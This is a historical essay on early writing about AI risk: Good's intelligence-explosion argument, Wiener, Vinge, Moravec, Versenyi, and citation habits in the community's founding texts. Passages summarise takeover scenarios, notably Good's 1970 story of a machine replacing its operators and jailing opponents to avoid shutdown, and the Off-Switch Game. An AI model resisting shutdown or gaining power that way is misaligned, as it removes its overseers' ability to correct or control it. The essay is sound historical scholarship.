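The 2012 timeline has no entry for Wiener, and his name comes up only in a passage by another writer that Muehlhauser added in a comment. The following year, MIRI asked Jonah Sinick to study how well people in the past had planned for future decades, and Wiener was one of the cases. In *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, Sinick told LessWrong that he was "struck by the strong overlap" between the site's discussions and Wiener's article, which had appeared 53 years earlier in one of the world's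 best-known journals. He presented the overlap as a discovery, and matched passages from the article with *Creating Friendly AI*, an essay by Yudkowsky about wishes, and the argument over tools and agents.

### Did Turing and Wiener become standard citations only in the 2010s?

The AI-risk community mostly did not build on earlier thinkers' warnings. *Creating Friendly AI*, Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2003, and Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* do not use Turing's warnings or Wiener's article in their arguments. Yudkowsky wrote in the chapter that, as of January 2006, he knew of no major works on the topic to cite.

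*AI risk bibliography (draft)*, which appeared on LessWrong in 2012, lists Butler, Good, Minsky and Moravec but omits Turing and Wiener. Its stated policy was to include only extended discussions of AI risk, with some exceptions among the earliest sources. That might explain why Turing's short talks are missing, but it explains Wiener's absence less well, since his article is longer than Butler's letter.

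The change is clearest in two papers from Russell's group at Berkeley. One of them, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), opens with Wiener's sentence about the purpose put into the machine. It then treats the problem as a game between a human and a robot. Both score points according to what the human wants, but only the human knows what that is at the start, so the robot has to find out.

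This changes how the human should behave. Suppose a woman wants tea every morning and a robot is watching her make it. If she thinks only about today's tea, she will take the packet on the counter. If she is playing the game well, she may open the cupboard to show the robot where she keeps the rest, because it will make the tea tomorrow. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the human's best strategy is not, in general, to do what would be best if she were alone. They also showed that finding the best joint strategy is equivalent to a standard planning problem in which a single decision-maker has incomplete information.

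Wiener had no such method; it came from Russell's earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning. But Wiener's sentence stated the problem briefly, without mentioning superintelligence, consciousness or the Singularity, and he was a famous mathematician writing in *Science*. Machine-learning researchers found him a more reassuring authority than people writing on a mailing list, and he really had stated the problem before they did.

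*The Off-Switch Game* (November 2016) opens with Turing's radio remark about turning off the power. Turing had considered how people would feel if they could still do this, and Russell's group asked when a machine would let them. In the game, the robot moves first and can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human can let it go ahead or switch it off. Like Russell's uncertain robot, it may do better by waiting.

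Because both papers came from one laboratory, they are weak evidence that the citations were standard across the field by 2016. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", also from 2016, cites neither man. Russell cited both again in *Human Compatible* (2019), which reached a much wider audience.

Writers outside the AI-risk community had continued to discuss Wiener. The philosopher Laszlo Versenyi wrote about him in the journal *Ethics* in 1974. LaChat's *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, a 1986 article in the AAAI's magazine, opened with Wiener's book *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). Mainstream AI researchers could therefore have come across Wiener's ethical writing decades before Sinick did. Russell came from mainstream AI research, which may be why his group turned to Wiener when Yudkowsky and Bostrom had not.

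### Minsky and Moravec

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote an afterword for the 1984 edition of Vinge's novella *True Names*. In it, he warned that the more freedom people give a servant to choose its methods, the more they risk finding out too late that it has misunderstood their goals. He illustrated this with "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" and "The Monkey's Paw", two stories Wiener had also used. He also thought that a slight design mistake might lead a machine built to increase its own power to put its goals ahead of ours.

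Minsky's readers were science-fiction fans, some of whom later joined the extropian list. In scholarly work on AI risk, he is better known for the Riemann hypothesis example, which Russell and Norvig's textbook introduces only as something Minsky "once suggested". Bostrom's 2002 example of a solar-system calculator is very similar, but there is no evidence that he got it from Minsky.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote *Mind Children* (1988) for general readers. He agreed that intelligent machines would threaten human existence, but argued for rushing to build them anyway. He thought that a virus, an asteroid or the death of the sun would sooner or later destroy any culture that stood still. He reasoned that bigger disasters are rarer and that a culture can survive them if it is large and capable enough, so one that grows quickly enough has a chance of lasting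 for ever.

Growth can make permanent survival likely if it reduces the risk of destruction fast enough. If the risk stays at 10 percent per century, the chance of surviving ten centuries is about 35 percent, and the chance of surviving forever is zero. But if growth halves the risk each century, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the chance of surviving forever is about 81 percent.

Moravec's argument works only if the machines do not add more risk than they remove. He was writing about the survival of "our culture" and saw intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, so by his standard the argument could succeed even if there were no people left.

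Of the forerunners in this section, Moravec is the most likely to have influenced the community's founders directly. Bostrom used his estimate of the brain's computing power in 1998. Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken*, which Yudkowsky read as a boy, describes Moravec's ideas about copying minds into computers. Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* and Bostrom's 2003 paper both make a case for haste similar to the one in *Mind Children*, but with nanotechnology as the danger instead of asteroids. They may not have taken the argument from that book, but both men were certainly familiar with Moravec's ideas.

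### The neglected writers

In a 1966 book about life on other worlds, the British writer C. Maxwell Cade described how an arms race might lead people to hand over power to machines voluntarily. Building a superhuman machine would take a major national effort, so any country that succeeded would want to use it for its most important decisions. Restricting the machine's information would make its advice worse, but without restrictions it would in effect be governing the country. A country with such a machine would dominate its rivals, so they would have to build their own or submit. Cade expected the process to end in a dictatorship over the whole Earth.

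Muehlhauser noted that Cade's scenario anticipated what Bostrom later called a "singleton", a world with one supreme decision-maker. In it, governments give the machine power because they fear one another, so it doesn't have to escape or deceive anyone. In his early work, Yudkowsky focused much less on this danger than on the danger of a machine with the wrong goals.

Julius Lukasiewicz, an engineer, wrote in *The Ignorance Explosion* (1974) that an "ultraintelligent machine" might save humanity or make it redundant. He thought it unlikely that "a merely intelligent man" could predict which it would do. Vinge made the unpredictability of superhuman intelligence famous nearly twenty years later. Lukasiewicz used Good's term, so his book is better evidence that people were reading Good than that they were reaching the same conclusions on their own. He has had a modest revival, and Burden et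 al. cite him among the early writers on machines taking over.

In the history that accompanied the timeline, Muehlhauser also suggested that *The Mighty Micro* (1979), an international bestseller by the psychologist Christopher Evans, might contain the earliest popular discussion of machine superintelligence. Its success shows that, before the web, the idea could reach a large public without leading a group of people to work on it.

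Versenyi's "Can Robots Be Moral?" (1974) contains the best argument of the group. The timeline lists it only under "see also", but Muehlhauser quoted it at length in the comments. Versenyi started from what he called Wiener's "slave paradox", in which people want a robot that can think for itself but also want it to pursue only their goals.

He considered three ways to make such a robot safe. The designers could build all of their purposes into it, so that it would not seek anything else. But they would then need to know exactly what people want and need in every situation that might arise.

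A robot's designers could instead give it an overriding rule, such as Asimov's law that a robot may not harm a human being or allow one to come to harm. Versenyi replied that this requires the same knowledge. For example, a robot nurse has to decide whether to give a patient a painful treatment that he has refused. The rule doesn't settle this, because the robot still has to work out which choice would harm him. If the answer depends on 20 yes-or-no facts about the patient, there are more than a million possible cases (2²⁰), and with 30 facts, more than a billion.

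Finally, they could make the robot identical to a human being, with the same kind of body, brain and upbringing, so that it would know as well as any person what is harmful. Versenyi thought this would severely limit the robot's usefulness. It might not be safe either, since people sometimes knowingly hurt others.

Versenyi's argument is weak because it assumes that the designers must supply all the knowledge beforehand. A person can learn to handle a million cases by generalising from a much smaller number. In both Yudkowsky's 2001 design and the Berkeley group's game, the machine starts out uncertain and learns what people want, so neither would need complete knowledge at the start. But the machine would still have to generalise correctly to situations that neither it nor its designers have seen. In 2003 Yudkowsky made much the same objection to Hibbard's happiness recogniser.

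### Why did the warnings not found a field?

These writers had no common audience. Butler wrote for a colonial newspaper, Turing for radio listeners, Cade for people curious about other planets and Versenyi for moral philosophers. Anyone they convinced had no organisation to join and no obvious next step. In 1970 Good called for an association to study the problem, but nobody formed one.

Burden et al. emphasise that the early writers lacked a formal framework or observations to support their claims. The lack of observations was probably more important. Wiener discussed John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's mathematical theory of games in the same article as his warning, and the economic theory behind Omohundro's 2008 argument was decades old by then. But hardly any machines pursued goals outside simple games, so researchers had little to experiment on, and no company or government had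 a pressing reason to pay them.

In September 1960 Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's draughts program, published a rebuttal of Wiener in *Science*. He argued that a machine has no will of its own and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, it produces only what people have put into it. Samuel was right that his program had no wishes, but the bottle factory in Wiener's example has none either, and it ruins its owner by following his instructions.

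Wiener did try to organise people over the threat automation posed to jobs. He believed it would cause a depression far worse than that of the 1930s unless society prepared for it, and soon after the Second World War he contacted trade-union leaders. According to *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, another of Sinick's posts, he failed to persuade them to take the matter seriously. A reader who had looked at Wiener's own account replied that Wiener had only written a few letters to two or three officials.

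Sinick judged the forecast naive. American unemployment was around 6 percent when Wiener raised the alarm and around 7 percent in later decades, compared with 20 percent in the Great Depression. MIRI's *How effectively can we plan for future decades* (2013) repeated the verdict and suggested that Wiener had relied too heavily on one big idea. Some readers objected that Wiener's prediction was about machines able to do any job an average person could do, which nobody had built yet. When asked in the paper's LessWrong discussion for evidence that Wiener had not tried hard enough to understand other people's views, Sinick no longer remembered his reason, but thought it had come mainly from a general belief that people rarely do so.

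In 2013 MIRI used Wiener as a test of whether anyone can plan decades ahead, and he failed the test. Three years later Russell's group quoted him as one of the first people to explain the problem it was trying to solve.

### Was the history worth doing?

The day after Muehlhauser posted the timeline, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had been on the extropian list, doubted that it had been worth Muehlhauser's time. Dai thought that most LessWrong readers had little interest in history for its own sake, and that knowing who first had an idea would not help them decide what to do about AI.

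Muehlhauser answered that research assistants had done most of the work. He hoped the timeline would reduce hero worship by showing how many people had contributed, and help readers estimate how often people reach the same conclusions independently. He had also seen a small chance of finding a good idea that was new to him, but he found none. Another reader, Vladimir Nesov, suggested that the list could show newcomers that publications on the subject went back many decades.

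It is hard to tell from the timeline how many discoveries were independent, since Turing had read Butler and Lukasiewicz had taken his term from Good. Muehlhauser's failure to find new ideas is also hard to interpret. He grouped the old works under concepts the community already used in 2012, such as "perverse instantiation", which made familiar ideas easier to notice than new ones.

A reader called Dmytry objected that Muehlhauser had cherry-picked believers and left out sceptics. Muehlhauser asked who had criticised these ideas before 1993. Dmytry replied that people rarely bother to criticise an idea until it becomes popular. Neither mentioned Samuel, whose reply to Wiener would have been a good answer to Muehlhauser's question.

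The timeline did find readers. A later copy of *AI Risk & Opportunity* lists ten posts and comments that link to it, the latest from June 2022. Three are instalments of the online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A week after questioning the value of the history, Dai put a copy of the extropian archive online because search engines could not index the original.

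## How did Good's 1965 paper become a standard citation?

The statistician I. J. Good is one of the early writers mentioned most often in discussions of AI risk. Nearly all the quotations come from one paragraph of his long 1965 article, which is mostly about how brains store meaning and recall facts.

Good grew up in London and earned a doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge. During the Second World War he worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, where they played chess and talked about intelligent machines. He moved to Virginia Tech in 1967 and died in 2009, aged 92. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his 2013 book on the dangers of AI, James Barrat writes that Good drove a sports car with the number plate 007 IJG and stood over his secretary while she sealed envelopes.

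### What the rest of the paper is about

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) expanded on talks Good gave in 1962 and 1963. The article is 58 pages long and appeared in a volume of the series *Advances in Computers*. Good spent about four pages on what ultraintelligent machines would be and what they would be worth, and twenty on "cell assemblies".

The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that the brain represents an idea by a cell assembly, a group of neurons that tend to fire together. Good suggested that assemblies contain smaller groups, which he called subassemblies, and that different assemblies can share some of them. Activity in one assembly would then partly activate others, which might be how one memory brings back another. He guessed that sleep gives half-formed subassemblies time to settle.

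Good thought brains store meanings because storing exact words would be wasteful. Suppose people can express every idea in 100 ways and the brain stores each wording separately. To associate two ideas, it would need 100 × 100 = 10,000 links, one for each pair of wordings. If it stores each idea once, it needs only one link.

This mattered to Good because he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network. People would teach it by reward and punishment, as they teach a child, so its designers would not have to solve every problem about meaning beforehand. These were good guesses about how AI would develop. He was less accurate in suggesting that tiny radio transmitters might connect the artificial neurons, and in predicting that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist by 2000.

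The article opens, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good gave little argument for this. He wrote that such a machine would give people a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that it might solve problems "created by microbes and men" as well as the social problems it caused.

Another writer had estimated that the economist J. M. Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world, so Good called that amount a "keynes" and valued the machine at about a million of them. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a keynes, or £100 million, to build it. On these figures, the project is worth paying for if its chance of success is better than one in a billion. Supporters of the Singularity Institute offered Karnofsky much the same reasoning almost fifty years later. But Good also wrote that "the sign is uncertain",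 because the machine might make the human race redundant, and if its value is negative, a higher chance of success makes the investment worse.

### The argument in the famous paragraph

Good's reasoning has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
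4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, as long as "the machine is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The third step is stronger than it may look. If the first ultraintelligent machine is the best that people can design, it should be able to design a better one, because it is far better than people at design. The same reasoning applies to each successor, unless the machines reach some physical limit.

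The gap comes at the fourth step. Even if every machine can build a better one, it doesn't follow that the improvements add up to much. If A₀ is the ability of the first machine and g₁, g₂ and so on are the gains in each later generation, then after n generations ability is

Aₙ = A₀ × (1 + g₁) × (1 + g₂) × … × (1 + gₙ)

The result depends on how quickly the gains shrink. In each row of this table, every machine is better than the one before it, and the first gain is 50 percent.

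| Gains in successive generations | Ability after 10 generations | After 100 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50%, … | 58 times the start | about 4 × 10¹⁷ times | grows without limit |
| 50%, 25%, 16.7%, 12.5%, … | 3.7 times | 11 times | grows without limit, but ever more slowly |
| 50%, 25%, 12.5%, 6.25%, … | 2.4 times | 2.4 times | levels off near 2.4 times |

Ability grows without limit only if the gains add up to infinity. In the last row they add up to 100 percent, so ability levels off. In the middle row ability has no ceiling, but nobody would call its growth an explosion.

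The time between generations matters as well. If every generation added 50 percent, but the first took a year to design and each later one took twice as long as the one before, ten generations would take 1,023 years. In his paragraph, Good doesn't discuss the size of the gains or the time between them. Chalmers's 2010 version of the argument makes the assumption about gains explicit.

A few years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling. He mentioned in a note that a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, as some businesses and countries do, but he preferred other explanations of why people are not cleverer. For example, a much larger head might make them top-heavy. If machines did hit a ceiling, he hoped that human geniuses could be bred who might find a way past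 it. One of the book's editors objected in brackets that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress on them.

None of this settles how fast the gains would shrink, which depends on how hard AI research becomes as machines improve. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Machines are therefore starting to do the work described in Good's third step, but their share of it doesn't measure how much each generation improves on the last.

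The condition in the fifth step is odd, because a machine docile enough to give honest advice about controlling it would seem to be under control already. The condition makes more sense if the advice is about later machines, or about keeping the first one docile as it changes. Good seems to have liked this general approach. In a 1982 paper quoted in Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline, he suggested that people might build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems of making a machine ethical. This plan depends on the first machine being trustworthy before anyone has solved those problems.

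### Good's earlier versions

Good had been working towards the idea for more than ten years. In 1951, in a review of a book by the physicist D. R. Hartree, he wrote that once machines could do their own programming, they would probably overtake people intellectually.

Good described the intelligence explosion in a lecture at an IBM laboratory on 17 December 1958, when he was working for the Royal Naval Scientific Service. IBM printed the lecture in June 1959 as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). It was mainly about the perceptron, an early neural network designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. Good thought Rosenblatt's main contributions included choosing a good name and getting a lot of publicity.

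Near the end, Good imagined a machine costing about $100 million that could design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. He thought the result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. He wrote, "The important thing will be to give them the aim of serving human beings."

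He also expected the change to be sudden. He thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it was near a "critical size", so little time would pass between having no very good machines and having a great many. He favoured more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

This passage is closer to later work on AI safety than the one people usually quote. Good named extinction as a possible result, connected the outcome to the machines' goals, and recommended a kind of research because it would make the transition less abrupt. By 1965 he had replaced the advice about goals with the vaguer condition that the machine be docile.

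Von Neumann had also used the words "critical size" and "explosive" in his 1949 lectures on machines that build other machines. Good cited von Neumann in 1959, but for work on getting reliable results from unreliable parts. Good may have heard about the lectures, or both men may have borrowed the words from nuclear physics.

Good wrote the 1962 version, the most cheerful of the three, for a collection of speculative ideas by scientists. He suggested starting with a machine as intelligent as a small lizard. He thought that with much more money, people could probably get from there to a machine with the potential of a human baby, and a little more would give them a baby Newton. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. He wanted there to eventually be only one such machine, under United Nations control. If America and Russia each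 built one first, he expected the two machines to meet at a summit conference and decide to join together. He guessed all this would happen in 1978.

The 1965 version was easier to quote than the 1959 one. It named the idea, began with a definition, and fitted a whole argument into one paragraph. The 1959 version appeared in a company research report that few people would have come across.

In the middle of the famous paragraph, Good referred readers to three of his earlier works, including the 1951 review and the 1959 lecture. People who quote the paragraph usually leave this reference out. Such cuts are normal, but this one removed the paragraph's only pointer to his remark about extermination.

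### What Vinge kept and what he cut

Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) gave Good's paragraph its most important early audience. Vinge wrote the essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, put it online, and let anyone copy it.

Vinge quoted the paragraph from the definition to the condition about docility. After an ellipsis, he added a sentence from Good's conclusions, 45 pages later, in which Good predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive in the twentieth century. Vinge left out the end of that sentence and the next one, in which Good predicted that the explosion "will transform society in an unimaginable way". This cut the words closest to Vinge's own main idea, that people cannot foresee what will happen after the Singularity.

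Vinge, who wrote science fiction himself, also left out Good's opening sentence about survival and his remark, directly after the quoted paragraph, that people seldom made this point outside science fiction. Good had added that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously.

Vinge then said that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway" but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. That is a fair criticism of the paragraph, but it is less fair to Good because he went on, within about a page, to raise the possibility that people would become redundant, and he had mentioned extermination in a 1959 lecture. Vinge may not have known of the lecture, since the 1965 paper is the only work by Good among his listed sources.

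It is hard to tell how much of the idea Vinge got from Good. Vinge's web page *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* dates his first published piece on the Singularity to January 1983, ten years before this essay, so he could have had the idea before he found Good's paper. But in the essay's annotated source list, he asked readers to help him find Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which he clearly remembered hearing about in the 1960s. The rule is to treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you, and Vinge hoped superhuman minds might follow something like it. He had therefore met at least one of Good's ideas long before 1983, though this doesn't show when he read the paper on ultraintelligent machines.

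A shortened version of the essay, *Technological Singularity*, came out in the magazine *Whole Earth Review* the same year. It has the long quotation but not the Meta-Golden Rule, so its readers encountered Good only through that one passage. Moravec kept a copy on his website with the material for the first chapter of his 1998 book, so he had Good's paragraph in Vinge's edited form, whether or not he had also read the original.

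### From Vinge to the textbook

Some people read Good's paper independently of Vinge. Lukasiewicz's 1974 article "The Ignorance Explosion" repeated Good's opening sentence about survival almost word for word, adding a cautious "may". That sentence isn't in the paragraph Vinge later quoted.

The extropians had heard of Good by 1998, when Hanson invited him to the symposium on Vinge's idea. But until 2005, anyone who wanted to read the paper needed a library that held the sixth volume of *Advances in Computers*. In March of that year, Virginia Tech's statistics department reissued a three-page extract as a technical report. In September, in the notes for a conference talk, Vinge (2005) thanked Robert Bradbury, a regular on the extropian list, for what appeared to be a complete copy online. A retyped text that was on the web by 2011 still contains the typist's queries, including one about an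 exponent in the sentence on the chance of success.

The best-known citations date from that year or later. For each writer, the table lists a year by which they had cited Good and the evidence on whether they found him through Vinge.

| Writer | Had cited Good by | Did Good come through Vinge? |
|---|---|---|
| Lukasiewicz | 1974 | No. Vinge had not yet published on the subject. |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Probably. In *The Singularity Is Near* he goes from von Neumann to Good, as Vinge did, and then to Vinge. |
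| Bostrom | 2005 | Probably. His history of transhumanism discusses Good and Vinge together, and he had known Vinge's essay for years. |
| Yudkowsky | 2007 | Probably. He had been reading Vinge since about 1996. |
| Russell and Norvig | 2009 | Unclear. Their textbook discusses Vinge straight after Good. |
| Chalmers | 2010 | Unclear. He cites both and treats Good's paragraph as the original statement of the argument. |
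| Muehlhauser and Salamon | 2012 | Not only through him. They cite four of Good's works. |
| Barrat | 2013 | Not only through him. He discusses parts of the paper that Vinge left out. |

This kind of evidence supports only a probable conclusion. Copied mistakes would be better evidence. The added sentence from Good's conclusions and a typing slip in the definition, "any any man", could both show that a quotation was copied from Vinge's essay. Bostrom's and Barrat's quotations have neither, so both men probably took the wording from somewhere else, even if Vinge had first drawn their attention to it.

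In his 2007 post "Three Major Singularity Schools", Yudkowsky complained that people were using "Singularity" for several different ideas. He distinguished the intelligence explosion, which he traced to Good and supported himself, from Kurzweil's steadily accelerating technology and Vinge's unpredictable future. By citing Good, the Singularity Institute could explain its position without defending Kurzweil's dates or Vinge's claim that nobody could see past the event. Avoiding Vinge's claim was important because the institute hoped to work out in advance what a superhuman machine would do.

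Good's biography also made him a reassuring person to cite. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom introduced him as the mathematician who had been chief statistician in Turing's codebreaking team, and said he might have been the first to set out the essentials of the scenario. Good's war record is good evidence that he was clever, but it has little bearing on the returns to AI research, on which nobody in 1965 had any data.

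In 2014 Bostrom called the passage "oft-quoted". Russell and Norvig's textbook had probably helped spread it, since a student who found it there could cite Good without reading him or Vinge.

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which MIRI published in 2013, begins with Good's paragraph and then turns to the gap at its fourth step. Yudkowsky treated self-improvement as a form of investment, in which a mind uses the results of its intellectual work to improve itself and can then do more work. The outcome depends on the return it gets each time. He also discussed whether an explosion would happen in one place or across many systems, which had been his main disagreement with Hanson in 2008. He called the subject an open problem, and so was much less certain than Good, who had written that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

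Others have since given Good more credit than the record supports. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* dates the concept to the 1965 paper, but Good did not use the word "singularity", and he had described the explosion almost seven years earlier. People also now quote the paragraph from secondary sources. A 2017 Roanoke College course page takes it from Barrat's book and credits both Good and Barrat.

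### The paper almost nobody cited

Good's fullest discussion of the danger had much less success. It appeared as *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) in the first issue of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*. He divided computers into thirteen generations, five of which did not exist yet, and proposed "press-button peace" through computerised international cooperation. He also repeated his argument that an ultraintelligent machine might arrive within a few decades, and suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers.

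Muehlhauser included long extracts from Good in his timeline. In one, Good hoped that by 1980 people would have thoroughly discussed "the implications and the safeguards". He thought the consequences could be so large, good or bad, that even a small chance of the machine arriving soon was reason enough to begin the discussion.

In another extract, Good explained why people could not rely on switching the machine off, which Turing had considered in his 1951 broadcast. Good's machine recommends that its operators be well-paid older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it replaces these operators with robots. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", after the English workers who smashed machines, and if necessary has them imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people should watch the machines' "motivation", as they should with politicians.

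A government might agree to each step in this story, because the machine's advice would usually be good. That makes the story more convincing than one in which the machine simply seizes power. Good did not explain why the machine would resist being switched off, but Omohundro supplied a reason in 2008.

Good also asked whether it would matter if machines replaced people altogether. If the machines were not conscious, their society might be complex and interesting, but nobody would be there to find it so. He gave such a "zombie world" a value of zero, which was higher than the negative value he gave the many human societies in which a few people lived in luxury and most lived in misery. Leslie made the point about unconscious machines in 1996, apparently without knowing that Good had made it.

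Readers in the 1970s seem to have noticed Good's 1970 paper mostly because he let slip some details of his secret wartime work with Turing. The chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012) cited it alongside his papers of 1959, 1965 and 1982, and was apparently the first work to cite it for its discussion of superintelligence. By then the Singularity Institute was already roughly the kind of association Good had proposed, though there is no sign that its founders had heard of his proposal.

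The 1970 paper was in a journal that few computer scientists read, and Vinge had not mentioned it. Good's 1965 paper had also already stated the main argument in an easily quoted form. Later writers who wanted a source for the intelligence explosion could cite the 1965 paper, and most had no reason to look for another.

### From "survival" to "extinction"

Barrat complained that people who quote the famous paragraph almost always leave out the paper's opening sentence about survival and the condition about docility. He was right about the opening sentence. Vinge dropped it, Bostrom introduced the paragraph without it, and an abstract in Pablo Stafforini's online catalogue begins with the definition instead. But Vinge and Bostrom both kept the condition about docility.

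With the missing sentence included, Good seems to be urging people to build the machine soon. Without it, the paragraph can pass for an early warning that ends with a reminder about control. Readers who know Good only as a forerunner of AI safety are likely to miss that he was in a hurry, as Yudkowsky was in 2000 and Bostrom was in 2003.

Barrat made the opposite mistake. Because of the opening sentence, he had always grouped Good with optimists like Kurzweil. While he was researching his book in Blacksburg, Virginia, Good's former assistant Leslie Pendleton told him that Good had changed his mind, and gave him a short biography of himself Good had written in 1998. The IEEE Computer Society had asked Good for it when giving him an award. Nobody read it out at the ceremony, and Barrat thought probably only Pendleton knew it existed.

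Good wrote the biography in the third person. He quoted the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, noted that he had written it during the Cold War, and said he now suspected the word "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent machines from taking over, and added, "He thinks we are lemmings."

Barrat called this a U-turn. Good's view had certainly changed, but he had not been a simple optimist before. He had written about extermination in 1959, an uncertain sign in 1965, and executed Luddites in 1970. His view of international rivalry had changed more clearly. In 1962 he expected the American and Russian machines to settle matters between themselves at a summit, but in 1998 he thought people would lose control because of rivalry between countries.

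Barrat is less reliable on where the idea came from. He suggests that the Cuban Missile Crisis and Kennedy's assassination were on Good's mind in the years before he came up with the intelligence explosion. But Good had described the explosion in December 1958, and he finished the first draft of the 1965 paper in April 1963, seven months before Kennedy died. Barrat also says that IBM asked Good to evaluate the perceptron in 1960 and that the idea originated in talks he gave two years later, but Good had discussed both the perceptron and the explosion in his 1958 lecture. The Cold War may still explain the paper's opening sentence, since Good made that connection himself.

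The evidence for Good's change of mind is a short document that only Barrat has described, but he quotes it directly and got it from the person who managed Good's papers. When he published it in 2013, Vinge, Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been quoting the 1965 paragraph for years, and none of them had mentioned that Good no longer agreed with the opening sentence of his paper.

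## What did the community's founding texts cite?

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) was Yudkowsky's first long work on AI risk. The current edition has 278 pages and 20 references, which do not include Good's 1965 paper. Six of the references are works of fiction. Two others are Machiavelli's *The Prince* and a 1946 report from Los Alamos on whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

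The list isn't a reliable record of what the book cited in 2001 either. It includes Bostrom's "Existential Risks", dated 2002, and another entry gives 24 November 2012 as the access date for a web page, so the institute must have compiled or revised the list more than eleven years after the book came out. In 2001 the book was a set of web pages with links and a short appendix called "Relevant Literature". In the draft that Yudkowsky (2001) announced to a mailing list that April, the appendix took up about 1 of 748 kilobytes.

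The appendix recommends five books of nonfiction, ten of fiction, three films and two web pages. Only the web pages are specifically about Friendly AI. They are an essay by J. Storrs Hall on ethics for machines and Peter Voss's criticism of it. The narrow range was partly deliberate, since Yudkowsky took his quotations from a single encyclopedia of cognitive science so that readers would "only need to buy or borrow the one book".

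### Three lists compared

Yudkowsky circulated a draft of his AI chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2006, two years before the book appeared. A Korean translation, *전세계적 위험에 인공지능이 미칠 수 있는 긍정적•부정적 영향*, keeps the draft's 36-entry bibliography in English. The third list has 26 entries and comes from *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010), a short statement of the institute's position.

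In the table, a work counts as the community's own if its author had posted regularly to the extropian or SL4 lists, or had worked for the Singularity Institute or FHI. Anyone else's nonfiction about machines smarter than people counts as outside writing on superhuman AI, whether the author was worried or optimistic. Fiction and works on nanotechnology go under "other". The numbers in brackets are counts of doubtful cases.

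| Kind of work | *Creating Friendly AI*, 2001 | Yudkowsky's chapter, 2006 draft | Institute's overview, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream AI and computer science | 1 | 7 (1) | 4 |
| Psychology, philosophy and evolution | 6 (1) | 12 | 2 |
| Outside writing on superhuman AI | 1 | 4 (2) | 7 (3) |
| The community's own work | 2 | 5 (2) | 11 |
| Other | 10 (5) | 8 (3) | 2 (1) |
| Total | 20 | 36 | 26 |

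Some cases are doubtful because the person was on the edge of the community. Drexler chaired the Foresight Institute, Hibbard argued with Yudkowsky on SL4 but was never an ally, and Omohundro gave one of his two cited papers at the Singularity Institute's Summit. Other cases are doubtful because of their subject matter. Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* could be counted as AI or philosophy, and two of the novels and stories in the 2001 list are about dangerous machines. The 2006 draft cites both of Moravec's books for his writing on copying brains and on computing power, not on machines replacing people.

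The community's share rises from 10 percent in 2001 and 14 percent in 2006 to 42 percent in 2010. Deciding every doubtful case about people one way or the other gives ranges of 10 to 25 percent for 2001, 8 to 22 percent for 2006, and 42 to 58 percent for 2010. The share jumps after 2006 however these cases are decided.

The paper cites the community's own work partly because there was more of it to cite by 2010. *Global Catastrophic Risks* had come out, and the institute's fellows had started giving conference papers. A short overview of an organisation's position will also naturally cite that organisation. Still, a newcomer who followed the reading list at the end of the paper would have met almost nobody who doubted the argument. Three of its six works are by Bostrom and one is by Yudkowsky. The other two are Omohundro's paper on AI drives and an article on the cost-effectiveness of preventing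 extinction.

A third of the references in the 2006 draft are to psychology, philosophy or evolution. Yudkowsky spent much of the chapter warning against imagining an AI as a kind of person, and he supported this with studies of facial expressions, of how people picture God, and of natural selection. He also thought the knowledge needed for Friendly AI was spread across many fields. His AI references were mostly general or old, including the 1955 proposal that gave the field its name, a textbook, two popular books and a tutorial on neural networks. The only recent AI research he cited was Jürgen Schmidhuber's paper on programs that rewrite themselves.

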